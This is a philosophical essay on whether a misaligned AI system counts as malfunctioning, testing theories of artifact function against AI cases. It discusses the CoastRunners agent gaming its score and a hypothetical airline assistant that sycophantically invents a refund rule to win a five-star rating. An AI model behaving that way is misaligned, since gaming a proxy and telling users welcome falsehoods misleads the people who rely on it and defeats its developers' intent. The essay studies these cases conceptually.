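# Is a Misaligned AI System Malfunctioning? Theories of Artifact Function Applied to AI

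## What would it mean to say that a misaligned AI system is malfunctioning?

An AI system is misaligned when its behavior or aims do not match a standard people hold it to, such as its designers' intentions, the instructions it receives, or ordinary moral values. People describe such systems in two ways that are hard to reconcile. One is to call them broken. *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026), from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic body that monitors AI incidents, attributes the deletion of emails and the deception of users to the "use and malfunction" of chatbots and AI agents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts wrote for policymakers, likewise classifies loss of control over AI as a malfunction, alongside ordinary unreliability.

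A misaligned AI system can be described as malfunctioning or as "doing exactly what it was trained to do". Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, recounts a case that fits either description. Researchers trained an agent to get the highest score it could in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The agent looped around in circles, piling up points, and never finished the race. Two people can agree on everything the agent did and still disagree about whether it is broken, because they disagree about what it was for. It did superbly if it was for scoring points, but it failed if it was for winning races.

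If "exactly what it was trained to do" means only that the training and the input caused the agent's behaviour, the agent could still be broken. A broken machine's behaviour has causes too, as when a pipe bursts because its wall has corroded. Baker (2009) notes in *The Metaphysics of Malfunction* that the laws of physics apply equally to machines that work and machines that malfunction. So anyone who offers the training as a reply to "it is broken" has to mean that the agent was supposed to loop for points. But "trained to" can refer either to the purpose for which people ran the training or to the behaviour that the training reinforced, and in CoastRunners these differed.

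### Artifacts and their functions

Philosophers use the word "artifact" for an object that someone makes intentionally to accomplish some purpose, which is the standard definition according to the entry *Artifact* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Artifacts in this sense may include software as well as hammers, but not things people produce without meaning to, such as the shavings from carving wood. A trained AI system seems to qualify, since laboratories build it intentionally and for a purpose, but it fits the definition less well than a hammer does. Nobody writes out its behaviour line by line, and it ends up doing some things nobody wanted. A particular behaviour may therefore be more like an unintended by-product, as the shavings are.

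An artifact's function is what it is for, as opposed to the other things it happens to do. Artiga, in *A Dual-Aspect Theory of Artifact Function*, gives the example of a laptop fan, whose function is to cool the computer and whose noise is only an effect. The function sets a standard and the effect does not. There is something wrong with a fan that has stopped cooling, and nothing wrong with one that has merely gone quiet. The example in *Functions From Regulation* (2004) is a stapler on a desk: if it has staples in it and still will not staple, it is "not doing what it is supposed to do". (Philosophers dispute whether that "supposed to" already carries a value judgement.)

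Not every use of a thing creates such a standard. Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2014), in *On malfunctioning software*, consider a telephone used as a doorstop. If the door swings shut anyway, the telephone has not malfunctioned, because stopping doors is not its proper function, the function by which it can fairly be judged.

Philosophers also distinguish a type, meaning a design or model, from its tokens, the particular copies. A chipped tip on one screwdriver is a fault in the token, but if the design gave the tip the wrong shape, every copy has the fault, which is called a design error. To identify either kind of fault, we need a statement of what the thing is supposed to do, which engineers call a specification. Floridi and colleagues give the screwdriver's specification as "to turn screws".

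For AI systems, writing the specification is a research problem in its own right. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) lists defining a system's purpose and checking that the system works as specified as separate areas of work. This separation is sensible because a system can pass every check against a specification that requires the wrong thing. The CoastRunners agent, for example, would have met a specification that required a high score.

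### Misuse, wear and the limits of ability

Baker defines a malfunction as a failure to perform an artifact's intended function when that function is physically possible and a competent operator tries to use the artifact for it under the conditions its designers made it for. This definition handles most everyday cases. A car with an empty tank is not malfunctioning when it fails to start, because nobody intends cars to run without fuel. A computer that does nothing useful for a two-year-old is not malfunctioning either, because the child is not a competent operator. Perpetual motion machines and protective amulets fail every time, but in Baker's view they do not malfunction, because their intended functions are physically impossible. Her definition covers only failures to do the job, which is roughly what Floridi and colleagues call dysfunction. They also recognize a second kind of malfunction,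 "misfunction", in which an artifact does its job but has an avoidable and unwanted side effect, such as a camera that takes good pictures but overheats.

Misuse falls outside the definition because the person is not trying to get the artifact to do its own job. A criminal who gets a language model to help with malware seems to have misused a working product, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* separates malicious use from malfunctions. Whether the model was working properly, however, depends on its function. If refusing such requests is part of what the model is for, then it was both misused and malfunctioning when it complied.

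Wear is only one cause of malfunction. An old, cracked windscreen wiper malfunctions because it no longer cleans as well as one can reasonably expect of its type, but a new wiper made of defective rubber may clean just as badly. Baker's list of causes includes badly chosen materials (such as soft metal in a key), defective materials, defective design and damage. The file of numbers that makes up a trained model does not wear out with use, so wear cannot be what is wrong with a misaligned system.

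A limit of ability is different again. A cheap dart gun often misses, but Floridi and colleagues do not call it dysfunctional so long as it hits as often as other guns of the same type. Nor is a missile made for slow aircraft dysfunctional because it cannot catch a modern jet. The same reasoning applies to language models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, current systems underperform in languages that are less common in their training data. Clumsy Icelandic from a model that nobody built or sold for Icelandic speakers is a limit, not a malfunction. Lack of ability is usually a poor explanation for what people call misalignment. An agent skilled enough to find a scoring loop and keep circling through it could presumably have learned to finish the race.

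### How a language model comes to give the replies it gives

Companies build a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, in stages. In pretraining, the developer feeds a large neural network an immense amount of text, and an algorithm adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that set how strongly its parts connect, whenever its output is wrong. After weeks or months, this produces a base model with broad information and no particular job. The developer then trains the model further on feedback. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's replies, and the algorithm adjusts the weights towards the kind of reply they prefer. Developers typically alternate this training with tests until the model meets their specifications. The result is a single set of weights. The company can run many copies of it at once, so the trained model is the type and the running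 copies are its tokens. Another business, the operator, may then build a product on the model, such as a customer-service chatbot. The operator writes standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation, and the user types a request. The reply depends on the weights, the operator's instructions and the user's request.

In a hypothetical case, a laboratory trains an assistant to be honest and helpful, partly by rewarding replies that people approve of. An airline deploys the assistant on its website to keep refund payments low. A passenger whose flight was cancelled asks what she is owed. The assistant replies that under the airline's rules she can claim her whole fare in cash, plus the cost of a hotel, within a year. The airline has no such rule, but the passenger is delighted and gives the reply five stars.

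The behaviour is plausible. The laboratory uses approval as a stand-in for honesty and helpfulness, and they usually go together, but a welcome falsehood can also win approval. In a report on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell people what they want to hear, Fortune (2026) observed that people might appreciate, at least in the moment, a chatbot that makes them feel better about the wrong choice.

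### Misaligned with what?

We can't say whether the airline's assistant is misaligned without specifying what it should be aligned with. Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, distinguishes six things an AI system might be aligned with, and thinks none of the first five is enough by itself. He mainly has in mind cases where one person directs one system.

| Target | The system does what... | Why Gabriel does not stop there |
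|---|---|---|
| Instructions | the person tells it to do | Literal obedience can defeat the point of a request, as King Midas found with his golden touch |
| Expressed intentions | the person intends it to do | People can intend harmful, irrational or misinformed things |
| Revealed preferences | the person's behaviour shows that she prefers | Behaviour also reflects addiction, malice and lowered expectations |
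| Informed preferences | the person would want if she were rational and informed | A rational and informed person can still want to harm herself or others |
| Interests | is best for the person, objectively speaking | Stealing can be in someone's interest without being permissible |
| Values | it morally ought to do, as an individual or society defines this | People disagree about which values to choose and who may choose them |

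Gabriel himself favours alignment with moral principles, chosen by a process that people of differing moral beliefs could accept as fair.

If the passenger is the person in the table, the reply fails both her instruction and her intention, because she asked what she was owed and meant to learn the actual rule. It does satisfy the preference revealed by her five-star rating. But a better-informed version of her would not have wanted it, and it is bad for her, since she may now book an expensive hotel expecting money that will never come. If the airline is the person instead, the reply goes against its aim, because the assistant has promised a sum that the airline meant to keep. Had the assistant made up a stingier rule, it would have furthered the airline's aim and cheated the passenger. Either made-up rule would go against what the laboratory wanted, which was honest answers. "The assistant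 is misaligned" is therefore incomplete, like "the shop is to the left", until we specify a target and, for most targets, the person whose instructions, preferences or interests are at issue.

Saying what the assistant is misaligned with does not yet settle whether it is malfunctioning. A slot machine in perfect working order works against the player's interests, but it isn't broken. Misalignment with a given target is a malfunction only if meeting that target is part of the system's function. Baker writes of "the intended function" of an artifact, as if there were only one and it were clear whose intention counted. This does no harm with car brakes, her own example. The airline's assistant is a harder case because the laboratory and the airline intend different things for it, and its training rewarded something that neither quite intended.

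The accounts of artifact function surveyed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy differ mainly in how much weight they give to human intentions, and they offer three main candidates for the source of a function. On the intention account, an artifact's function comes from what its designers, makers or users intend it to do. In the refund case, those intentions include the laboratory's plan for an honest assistant and the airline's plan for a thrifty one. On the use account, function comes from the role an artifact actually plays, or from accepted practices of using it, so we would look at what airlines and passengers do with such assistants. On the reproduction account, the function is the effect for which people copied or kept earlier items of the kind, so it may matter a good deal which replies won approval during training.

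## Is an AI system's function whatever its makers intended?

On the simplest version of the intention account, an artifact's function is whatever its designer intended it to do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Karen Neander contrasts artifacts with the parts of animals. Birds' wings have the function of acting as airfoils because natural selection favoured wings that did so over a very long time. On Neander's view, a hammer needs no such history and gets its function as soon as a designer chooses it for some effect, even if he only hopes it will have that effect. Likewise, the heel of a shoe gets the function of knocking in a nail when someone chooses to use it that way.

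The shoe example makes the account look too broad, since it would give a function to anything that anyone picks up with a purpose in mind. Baker's account is stricter. Her 2007 book, quoted in Juvshik's *Function Essentialism about Artifacts*, ties an artifact's proper function to "the intentions of its designer and/or producer". The woman with the nail neither designed nor made the shoe, so its proper function remains protecting a foot. For a language model, the laboratory's intentions would count on Baker's account. The airline's might count too, because the airline produces its assistant by adding its own instructions to the laboratory's model.

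### What intentions can and cannot explain

Suppose a laboratory uses a new training method to build a translator, and the model produces gibberish. Most people would say that the prototype does not work, which implies that it is supposed to do something. But there are no earlier models of its kind, nobody has ever used it successfully, and it has no useful effect now. Only the laboratory's intention seems able to give it a function. Even the philosopher Ruth Millikan, who explains function mainly through a history of copying, appeals to intentions to account for prototypes. Philosophers who want to exclude intentions can still hold that a failed prototype has no function.

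It is harder to say the same about phantom functions, which people credit to things that have never been able to perform them. People make many fertility talismans, and it would be odd to claim that the talismans are not for anything. A modern case is a chatbot that a company sells as a way of contacting the dead. On the intention account, contacting the dead is the chatbot's function because that is what the company intended it to do.

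The intention-based account also makes breakdowns easy to understand, because a designer's intention does not go away when the thing breaks. On an alternative account, which goes back to Robert Cummins, a thing's function is roughly the causal contribution it makes to some larger system. Houkes and Vermaas (2010), in *Technical Functions*, object that an artifact that has stopped working makes no such contribution, so on this view it has no function that it is failing to perform.

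Theories that base function on the maker's intentions have trouble with functions that nobody intended. People who walk the same way from the kitchen to the vegetable garden every day may wear a path without meaning to, yet it seems to be for getting to the garden as much as a path laid on purpose. Similar cases arise with trained models. Suppose a general chatbot turns out to be good at spotting errors in prescriptions, and nurses come to rely on it before anyone at the laboratory hears of this. On Baker's version, spotting errors is not its proper function, and an error it misses is not a malfunction. If the laboratory then advertises the feature, the next missed error counts as a malfunction, although the model has not changed. This isn't absurd, since a company takes on some responsibility for a feature it advertises. But it ignores the nurses' reliance on the chatbot, and many philosophers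 think that what users do matters in its own right.

An artifact may also have no intended function. Baker holds that artifacts have intended functions by definition, but Juvshik replies that an artist alone in her studio can make something without intending it to have a function. A laboratory might likewise train a network just to see what a network of that size would do. If that network starts producing lies, those lies cannot be a malfunction on the intention account, though they may be bad by some other standard.

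### Baker's definition applied to AI

Baker, who offers her definition as a first attempt, counts a failure as a malfunction only if the intended function is physically possible, the operator is competent and the conditions are the ones the designers had in mind. On this definition, a malfunction happens only when somebody tries to use the artifact, so faults that have not yet had a chance to show don't count. *Malfunctioning Artifacts*, by Toyoshima and Jansen, repeats Jansen's earlier distinction between having a malfunction and malfunctioning. A car with fuel all over its ignition plug has a malfunction even while it sits in the garage, but it is malfunctioning only when somebody tries to start it and can't. The distinction matters for AI because laboratories test models before release to find out what they would do. A model that would lie to anyone who asked about refunds, but that nobody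 has yet asked, has a malfunction in Jansen's sense even though it has not malfunctioned in Baker's.

Baker adds the words about physical possibility to distinguish two kinds of flawed design. A device may explode because its designer overlooked how high the gas pressure would get, so the mechanism didn't operate as he expected. The mechanism of a perpetual motion machine operates as planned but still doesn't produce perpetual motion. Baker takes "perpetual motion machine" to mean a machine intended to produce perpetual motion, and "amulet" to mean an item intended to protect its user and harm her enemies. Both therefore have functions, but neither can malfunction by failing to perform them. The same would be true of the chatbot for contacting the dead.

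A competent operator is harder to define for a chatbot than for a car. Anyone who can type a question seems competent enough. But a laboratory could print a notice under every reply warning users to check important information, and then argue that a competent user would have checked. By asking more of its users, it could attribute most malfunctions to user error. Competence therefore has to depend on whom the designers built the system for, and they built chatbots for ordinary people who want answers. An AI agent that works unattended has no operator in the usual sense, but the person who gave it the task can fill that role.

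The conditions designers made a system for can also differ from the conditions they trained it in. Engineers call an input "out of distribution" when it is unlike anything in the training data, and models often do badly on such inputs. This explains a failure but doesn't excuse it if the model was meant to handle the input. If the laboratory offers its model to businesses of every kind, a question about an unfamiliar airline's refunds is within the conditions the model was meant for, whether or not anything similar came up in training.

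### Preston's objection and the use plan

The philosopher Beth Preston objects to giving designers' intentions so much weight, because she argues that those intentions themselves come from society. People form the intention to make a plate in societies that already have plates, and they pass on the intention along with the plates. People can think of putting a plate under a pot only where there are both plates and potted plants. She concludes that function does not begin with the designer's intention, since the same social process produces both purposes and proper functions. Similarly, the staff of an AI laboratory did not invent the idea of an assistant, and what they mean by "helpful" draws heavily on secretaries, librarians and earlier chatbots.

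A defender of intentions can reply that an intention still has its effect, wherever it came from. A cook who learned a recipe from her mother still decides that today's dough is for bread. If intentions and functions do come from the same process, they will normally agree, so to find out which matters we should look at cases where one is present without the other, such as talismans. People have reproduced talismans for a purpose, but never because they worked, and Preston's account of proper function normally requires successful performance. The intention account gives the more natural answer here, which is that talismans have a function.

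This reply does not show that intention alone is enough to give something a function. In an example Juvshik borrows from the psychologist Paul Bloom, somebody pushes dirt into a little pile and claims to have made a chair, but the claim doesn't make it one. Similarly, a laboratory might sincerely hope that an ordinary chatbot will predict earthquakes. If hoping were enough, the chatbot would malfunction every time it missed an earthquake, which is hard to believe.

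Houkes and Vermaas's theory of function puts designers' intentions first. It combines elements of the intentional, causal-role and evolutionary accounts, hence its name, ICE. The theory starts from the use plan, which is roughly a way of using an object to reach a goal. A kettle's designer works out both the vessel and how people are to use it, by filling it, heating it and pouring from it. The kettle's function is the capacity that the plan relies on, which is the capacity to heat water. The designer needs a justified belief that the plan will work, which requires some knowledge of what the object's physical make-up can do. The designer must also communicate the plan to users, who pass it on to one another. In *Produced to Use*, Houkes and Vermaas (2009) even propose that we characterise artifacts by their place in use plans instead of by their functions.

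They also take a liberal view of who counts as a designer. They include Alexander Graham Bell, who on their account developed the telephone to help people who were hard of hearing, the engineers who adapted it for general communication, and parents who use one to listen in on a sleeping child. The nurses would presumably qualify too, if they had worked out a way of checking prescriptions with the chatbot and had good evidence that it was reliable. The hopeful earthquake forecasters don't qualify, because nothing justifies their belief. This liberal view helps to account for functions that the original makers never intended.

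This requirement is hard to apply to neural networks. The designer of a kettle knows why metal carries heat, but nobody can explain from a language model's weights why it answers most questions correctly. Read strictly, the requirement would leave hardly any trained system with a function. That reading would be too strict for other artifacts as well. Houkes and Vermaas mean their theory to cover aspirin tablets, and people took aspirin for pain for decades before pharmacologists worked out how it acts. Its long record of success was enough justification. Laboratories have similar records for their models, from tests and from earlier versions, though the records are much better for some tasks than for others.

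### Doing the job by an unintended mechanism

When the assistant invents a refund rule, it fails to do what the laboratory intended. An AI system can also do what its makers intended by a mechanism they did not intend. Suppose another passenger asks the airline's assistant whether she may bring a small bag on board for free, and it correctly says yes. But training has led it to give whichever answer the passenger would like best, and the airline's baggage rule played no part in the reply.

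This is not a malfunction on Baker's definition, because there was no failure. Toyoshima and Jansen use a different formula, on which an artifact malfunctions if it has a function and does not perform it in the way it is supposed to. To apply that formula, we need to know whether the makers had a particular way in mind, and they often do. Juvshik points out that a digital watch is for showing the time digitally, and that a screwdriver is not supposed to drive a screw by being pushed from the end.

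The makers of a trained system usually have no particular mechanism in mind, because training determines it. If an unplanned mechanism were enough for a malfunction, every neural network would be malfunctioning all the time. But makers can have views about the mechanism without knowing its details. The reply about the bag was as good as any other if the laboratory wanted only correct answers, but it falls short if the laboratory wanted honest ones, since an honest answer is one that somebody gives because it seems true. The laboratory also has a practical reason to care about the mechanism, because the one that gets the bag right also produces the invented refund when a falsehood is more welcome than the truth.

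### Where intentions run out

Nobody at the laboratory had a view about what the assistant should tell a passenger about this airline's refunds. The staff have thought about only a tiny share of the questions people will type. If the assistant's function consisted of its makers' intentions about particular inputs, the assistant would have almost no function.

Makers' intentions are usually general. The designer of a screwdriver never thought about the screw that holds up your bathroom shelf, but the screwdriver is still for turning that screw, because the designer made it for turning screws. Similarly, the laboratory intended the assistant to answer honestly, and that intention covers the refund question, because an invented rule is not an honest answer.

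Makers' general intentions do not settle every case. Suppose a man asks an AI assistant to help him write a warm eulogy for his father, who was cruel. The laboratory intended the assistant to be honest and helpful, but nobody there considered which should take priority in a eulogy. The laboratory never thought about eulogies at all, whereas a carmaker excludes driving without fuel from a car's intended use.

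It seems better to accept that intended functions have gaps than to fill them with what the designers would have intended if they had thought about it. That would be a different account, because an actual intention is a state somebody was in, whereas a hypothetical one depends on whom we imagine asking and how we phrase the question. Two designers on the same team could easily answer differently. If neither a warm eulogy nor a frank one goes against anything the makers intended, then neither is a malfunction, whatever else may be wrong with it.

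"Be helpful" is also a much vaguer aim than "turn screws", but vagueness is common and, by itself, mostly harmless. Juvshik says the function of the chair he is sitting on is to "(somewhat) comfortably" seat one person. Comfort has no sharp boundary, but a chair with a nail sticking up through the seat clearly fails. Borderline cases would not worry Baker either, because she thinks there is no sharp line between a broken hammer and something that is not a hammer at all, and that this vagueness is part of reality itself.

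The more serious problem with helpfulness is that people can agree on all the facts and still disagree about what helps. Some would say that a kind exaggeration helps a nervous person, and others that it insults her. A laboratory that intended only "be helpful" could claim afterwards that it had intended almost any disputed reply, and nothing in the original intention would refute it. The invented refund is an easier case, because hardly anyone who knew about the hotel bill would call that reply helpful. Making the aim more precise solves the problem only if it is still the right aim, and the score in CoastRunners was precise but rewarded the wrong behavior.

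### A job that nobody knows how to guarantee

Suppose the laboratory intends its assistant never to make up a rule, but no known training method can guarantee that. Is the assistant then like a perpetual motion machine, whose failure to perform its function is not a malfunction?

On Baker's definition, each rule the airline's assistant invents is a malfunction, even if the best engineers in the world could not have prevented it. The definition requires only that performing the function be physically possible, whether or not anyone knows how to bring this about. No law of physics prevents an assistant from avoiding invented rules, and a program that told every passenger to ask the airline's staff would avoid them. The airline's assistant had only to state a rule or admit that it did not know one. If its makers had instead intended it to answer every question correctly, including calculations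 that no computer could finish before the stars burned out, its failure to do so would not be a malfunction. Baker's verdict on the invented rules seems right, since a boiler that burst had failed even when engineers had no way of making boilers that never burst.

ICE theory seems to lead to a different answer. If the designers are not justified in believing that the assistant will never invent a rule, they are not justified in ascribing to it the function of never inventing one, so an invented rule is not a failure to perform its function. At most, they might be able to ascribe a capacity to usually give accurate answers. This has the awkward consequence that a laboratory that did less testing would have less justification, and its product would therefore have a less demanding function. Baker's view is awkward too, because a laboratory could reduce malfunctions in the same model by intending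 it to do less.

The conflict mostly disappears if we stop writing the success rate into the function. A kettle's function is to heat water, not to heat it at least 9,990 times out of 10,000, although a buyer may care about that rate. To be justified in ascribing the function of answering honestly to an assistant, a laboratory needs good reason to think that people who ask it questions will generally get honest answers, not that it will never lapse. Once the assistant has that function, a lapse is a failure to perform it. How much the laboratory knew still matters a great deal to whether it was reasonable to sell the assistant, and Houkes and Vermaas do say they aim to evaluate how people use, design and describe artifacts.

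### Do the parts of a neural network have functions?

So far the question has been about whole systems. Researchers who study the inside of a language model also ask what its parts are doing, and whether a given pattern of activity represents, say, a government or a grapefruit. Hurshman argued in *Do opaque algorithms have functions?* (2024) that the makers' intentions cannot give such parts functions. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, an abstract for a 2026 conference, summarises the argument, which goes roughly as follows:

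1. A part of an artifact gets a function from its makers' intentions only if the makers have certain beliefs about how that part works.
2. The inner workings of an opaque neural network emerge in training, and its engineers have no such beliefs about its parts.
3. So the parts of an opaque neural network have no functions that derive from intentions.

The argument is somewhat persuasive, because engineers don't choose each pattern of activity in a language model the way an engineer puts a fan in a laptop, believing it will cool the machine.

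The reply in the abstract is to reject step 1. An AI system has a "deployment function" of doing something if people design, deploy or use it to do that thing. A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if the company trained it to predict the next word. A part of the system has a deployment function if it does something that contributes to what the whole is for, even if nobody knows about the part. Roman concrete, for instance, is unusually durable in seawater because certain minerals in it form tiny plates that resist fractures. The Romans could not have conceived of these plates, but according to the abstract, forming them was the minerals' function because this contributed to the durability the Romans wanted.

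The concrete is a good counterexample to step 1. It also fits how engineers treat parts in general. *The physical connection* (2006) shows that, for components, ICE theory can accommodate the engineers' view that things have their functions because of their physical structure. If makers intend a result for the whole, they do not seem to need a separate intention for every part that brings it about.

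On this definition, a part has a function because it contributes to what the system is for. A part that has failed is not contributing, so it seems to lose its function just when we want to call it faulty. Houkes and Vermaas raised this objection against Cummins. The abstract's answer is that the standard comes from the whole system. The system is supposed to behave in a certain way, so a part that does not make its "characteristic contribution" is malfunctioning.

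This account works only if we can tell which of a part's contributions is characteristic. With concrete, we can look at other sea walls, where the minerals did form plates. Every copy of a language model has the same weights, so looking at another copy won't help, but we can look at the same part across different questions. If a pattern of activity tracks dates correctly in thousands of conversations and gets one wrong, it makes sense to say that it malfunctioned in that one. If a part has never contributed to anything the system is for, it has no deployment function and cannot malfunction.

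The phrase "design, deploy, or use" creates a further problem. If a criminal uses a model to write malware, writing malware becomes one of its deployment functions, and refusing would count against the model. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that intention accounts have difficulty separating proper functions from improvised ones, because intentions are their only source of functions. The definition of a deployment function needs to restrict whose intentions count, as in Baker's version, or what can justify them, as in ICE theory, if it is to set the kind of standard that a claim of malfunction requires.

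The abstract's last argument is that researchers who look inside models want to predict failures and improve performance on the tasks people use the models for now. Functions that depend on present use suit those aims better than functions that depend on training history. That is a good reason for these researchers to define function by present use, but a weaker reason to deny that training can also give a system functions.

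So Hurshman's conclusion is too sweeping, since many parts of a network can have functions that nobody intended for them individually. But these functions are of limited help in deciding whether a whole system is malfunctioning. Suppose one part of the airline's assistant registers how welcome a reply would be. This helps the assistant answer usefully in most conversations, so the part has a deployment function. In the refund conversation the part worked perfectly, like an accurate thermometer in a badly designed heating system, but the assistant still gave the wrong answer.

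### The airline's reply

On the intention account, the assistant malfunctioned when it invented the refund rule. The laboratory intended it to answer honestly and helpfully, and the made-up rule was neither honest nor helpful. The passenger was a competent user asking an ordinary question on a website where the assistant was there to answer such questions, and an honest reply was physically possible. The reply also went against the airline's aim, so it was a malfunction by the airline's intention too.

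The passenger's five-star rating does not change this. The laboratory deliberately rewarded replies that people approved of, so in that sense the assistant was doing what it had learned to do. But approval was only a means to what the laboratory wanted. Similarly, a teacher who gives marks for correct answers wants her pupils to understand the subject, and a pupil who memorises the answer sheet has not done what she wanted, even if he gets good marks.

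The verdict would be different if the makers had wanted users to enjoy their conversations and come back, and had not much cared whether the replies were true. On the intention account, the assistant would then be working properly when it delighted the passenger with a false promise, and her complaint would be against the company. The assistant might behave identically under either aim, so we could not identify the aim by watching it. We would need evidence of what the makers wanted, such as which complaints they treated as bugs and what they did when they learned that users preferred a falsehood.

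## Can the way an AI system is used give it a function?

A company's aims can be hard to find out, but anyone can watch what its assistant does and how people use it. On the use account, these more public facts determine the assistant's function. But the role an assistant actually plays can differ from the accepted ways of using it, and whether the invented refund rule counts as a malfunction depends on which of the two determines its function.

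### The part a thing plays in a larger system

Cummins (1975) argued in *Functional Analysis* that when scientists say the function of the heart is to pump blood, they are explaining how the circulatory system manages to carry food and oxygen around the body. They break that ability down into simpler abilities, one of which is the heart's ability to pump. Similarly, an assembly line can turn out a finished product because each worker can do some smaller task. A worker's function on the line is whatever he does that helps to explain its output, so whistling is not his function there, even if he can whistle.

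In Cummins's definition, a part has the function of doing something, relative to a particular explanation of what the whole system can do, if two conditions hold:

1. The part is capable of doing that thing in the system.
2. The explanation is adequate, and it accounts for what the whole system can do partly by appealing to this capability of the part.

Neither condition involves anybody's intentions. Cummins also allows that regular use can give a thing a function. In his example, a large stone from a ruined ancient building lands on a mosaic, and local people tell the time by its shadow for centuries. Telling the time is the stone's function, though nobody put it there for that. In the same way, nurses who rely on a chatbot to check prescriptions would give it that function.

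The first condition invites Houkes and Vermaas's objection that a broken thing has no function left to fail at, since a heart that cannot pump does not meet that condition. In *Biofunctions*, Millikan (2021) gives the example of the rain cycle. Clouds have the function of producing rain in the system that refills lakes and rivers, but nothing in that system can malfunction. Cummins seems content with this. He grants that we can sometimes say a device's function is to prevent accidents even though it can't, but only when we are thinking of somebody's intentions, which he leaves aside.

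A defender of Cummins can reply that a capability always depends on conditions. A failing heart may not pump well unaided, but it can with medication. So it has the capability, and therefore the function. Its defect is that it needs help a healthy heart doesn't. Likewise, the airline's assistant might state the refund rules correctly whenever the airline includes them in its instructions, and make them up otherwise.

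This removes the contradiction, but only by relying on an idea of normal conditions. Perhaps the assistant should cope without the rules, if only by admitting that it doesn't know them, or perhaps the airline should supply them, as a driver should fill the tank. The causes and effects are the same on either view. Millikan makes the general point with a washing machine. Pouring in hot water from a bucket was an ordinary way to use a washer in the 1920s but isn't now, and we could not learn this by examining the machine alone.

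### "The purpose of a system is what it does"

The same difficulty affects a slogan that critics of AI companies sometimes quote, "the purpose of a system is what it does", which comes from the British management consultant Stafford Beer. According to *A System Is Designed to Do Exactly What It Does, Or...* (Jose, 2022), Beer's reason was that there is no point in claiming that a system's purpose is to do what it consistently fails to do.

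*The Purpose of a System is What it Does*, an essay in the newsletter Cybernetic Forests, applies the slogan in its title to Galactica, a language model that Meta presented as able to store and reason about scientific knowledge. Galactica wrote convincing research papers that contained false claims and cited some works that did not exist. Meta shut down the public demonstration after three days. The essay concludes that Galactica was "a misinformation engine".

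If that was its purpose, Galactica worked very well. But the essay also says that Galactica was not fit for purpose, which makes sense only if its purpose was something it did not do. Taken literally, the slogan makes malfunction impossible, as Cummins's definition does. A stopped clock's purpose would be to stand still, and the purpose of the agent that looped in CoastRunners would be to loop.

Beer's word "consistently" suggests a milder reading, on which a system's purpose is what it normally does. An assistant that invented a refund rule in one case out of a thousand would then be failing in that case. But if it invented a rule every time, inventing rules would be its purpose and nothing would be wrong with it. A fault should still count as a fault when it happens every time, just as every fan in a batch is faulty if they all arrive unable to turn.

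The slogan is more useful as advice about evidence. When a company knows what its system does and keeps running it, we have reason to doubt the company's stated aims. By the same reasoning, Meta's withdrawal of Galactica is some evidence that it had not wanted the system to produce misinformation, although public criticism alone may explain the withdrawal.

### Failing at a passing use

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Beth Preston thinks artifacts have both proper functions and "system functions", which are functions in Cummins's sense. The proper function of plates is to hold food, but while a stack of plates is pressing water out of tofu, that is its system function. If the stack is too light to press the tofu, nothing is wrong with the plates.

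A telephone used as a doorstop has the system function of holding the door open only as long as it can do so. If the door swings shut, the telephone has lost that function but has not malfunctioned. A telephone that can no longer make calls is malfunctioning, even if it still holds the door open.

Suppose a student uses the airline's assistant for her chemistry homework. As long as its answers help her, it has a system function in her studies. If it gets a formula wrong, it fails her but does not malfunction, because nobody made it to be a chemistry tutor or accepted it as one.

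Failure at a passing use can still be a sign that something is wrong. Scheele (2006), in *Social Norms in Artefact Use*, points out that a chair that can't hold someone standing on it probably can't hold someone sitting on it either. Similarly, if the assistant cannot follow a plainly worded question about chemistry, it may not follow one about baggage.

### When a use becomes a proper use

Preston bases a thing's proper functions on the history of how people have reproduced it, while Scheele looks at how a community uses it now. Scheele contrasts effective use, which is any use the thing's physical capacities make possible, with proper use, which is using the thing for what it is for. In his view, a use becomes proper when there is a stable pattern of people using the thing that way and the use is socially enforced, meaning that people have rights and obligations connected with it.

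Standing on chairs meets only the first requirement. Everybody does it, but if you stand on a swivel chair and fall off, you can blame only yourself, whereas if your car doesn't start, you may blame the manufacturer or the mechanic who repaired it. Designers usually settle what a thing is for, but Scheele thinks this is because society gives them the authority to do so. If everyone started using the thing differently, and people generally accepted this, its proper function would change.

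So the student's homework would not become a proper use just because thousands of other students copied her. That would also take something like schools recommending the assistant and the airline accepting complaints about its chemistry. The nurses' use could become proper more easily. A hospital might include the chatbot in its procedure for checking prescriptions, which would entitle nurses to rely on it and make the hospital responsible for the errors the chatbot missed. On Scheele's account, a missed error could then be a malfunction even if the laboratory had never advertised the feature.

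People can blame a manufacturer because of what a car is for, even if the car is for this partly because people can blame the manufacturer. Conventions often work this way, though it may seem circular. For example, drivers rightly blame anyone who drives on the wrong side of the road, and it is the wrong side partly because drivers blame people for using it.

A more serious worry is that a bad practice can be as stable as a good one. A lone criminal who gets a model to write malware does not make writing malware its proper function, but a market of criminals might, if they traded such models and demanded refunds when one refused. Scheele accepts that identical objects can have different proper functions in different groups. He also treats proper function as ethically neutral, so a gun's proper function can be to shoot people. On his account, the model's refusal would be a malfunction among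 those criminals, even if other people were glad of it.

Shared practice also affects how people are supposed to treat what a chatbot tells them. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes Amie Thomasson's view that what kind of artifact something is depends partly on norms about how to treat it. For example, after wiping up a spill, people normally throw away a paper towel but wash a sponge. Thomasson is writing about kinds, not functions, but similar norms help determine what counts as failure. A weather forecast and a horoscope may both be wrong about tomorrow, but only the forecast has failed, because people are supposed to rely on forecasts and not on horoscopes. The norms for chatbots are still unsettled, and some people treat a reply like an encyclopedia entry while others treat it like a tip from a stranger.

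### What is a general-purpose model for?

Many language models have no single use. A laboratory may offer one model that can draft letters, translate, write code and answer questions, and let customers decide what to do with it, so it is not obvious what the model is for.

On Cummins's account, we attribute a function to a thing only as part of a larger system that contains it, as a hive contains a bee. A model that is not yet part of any product would therefore have abilities but no function. Nothing it did could be a malfunction, although the products that businesses later built on it could malfunction.

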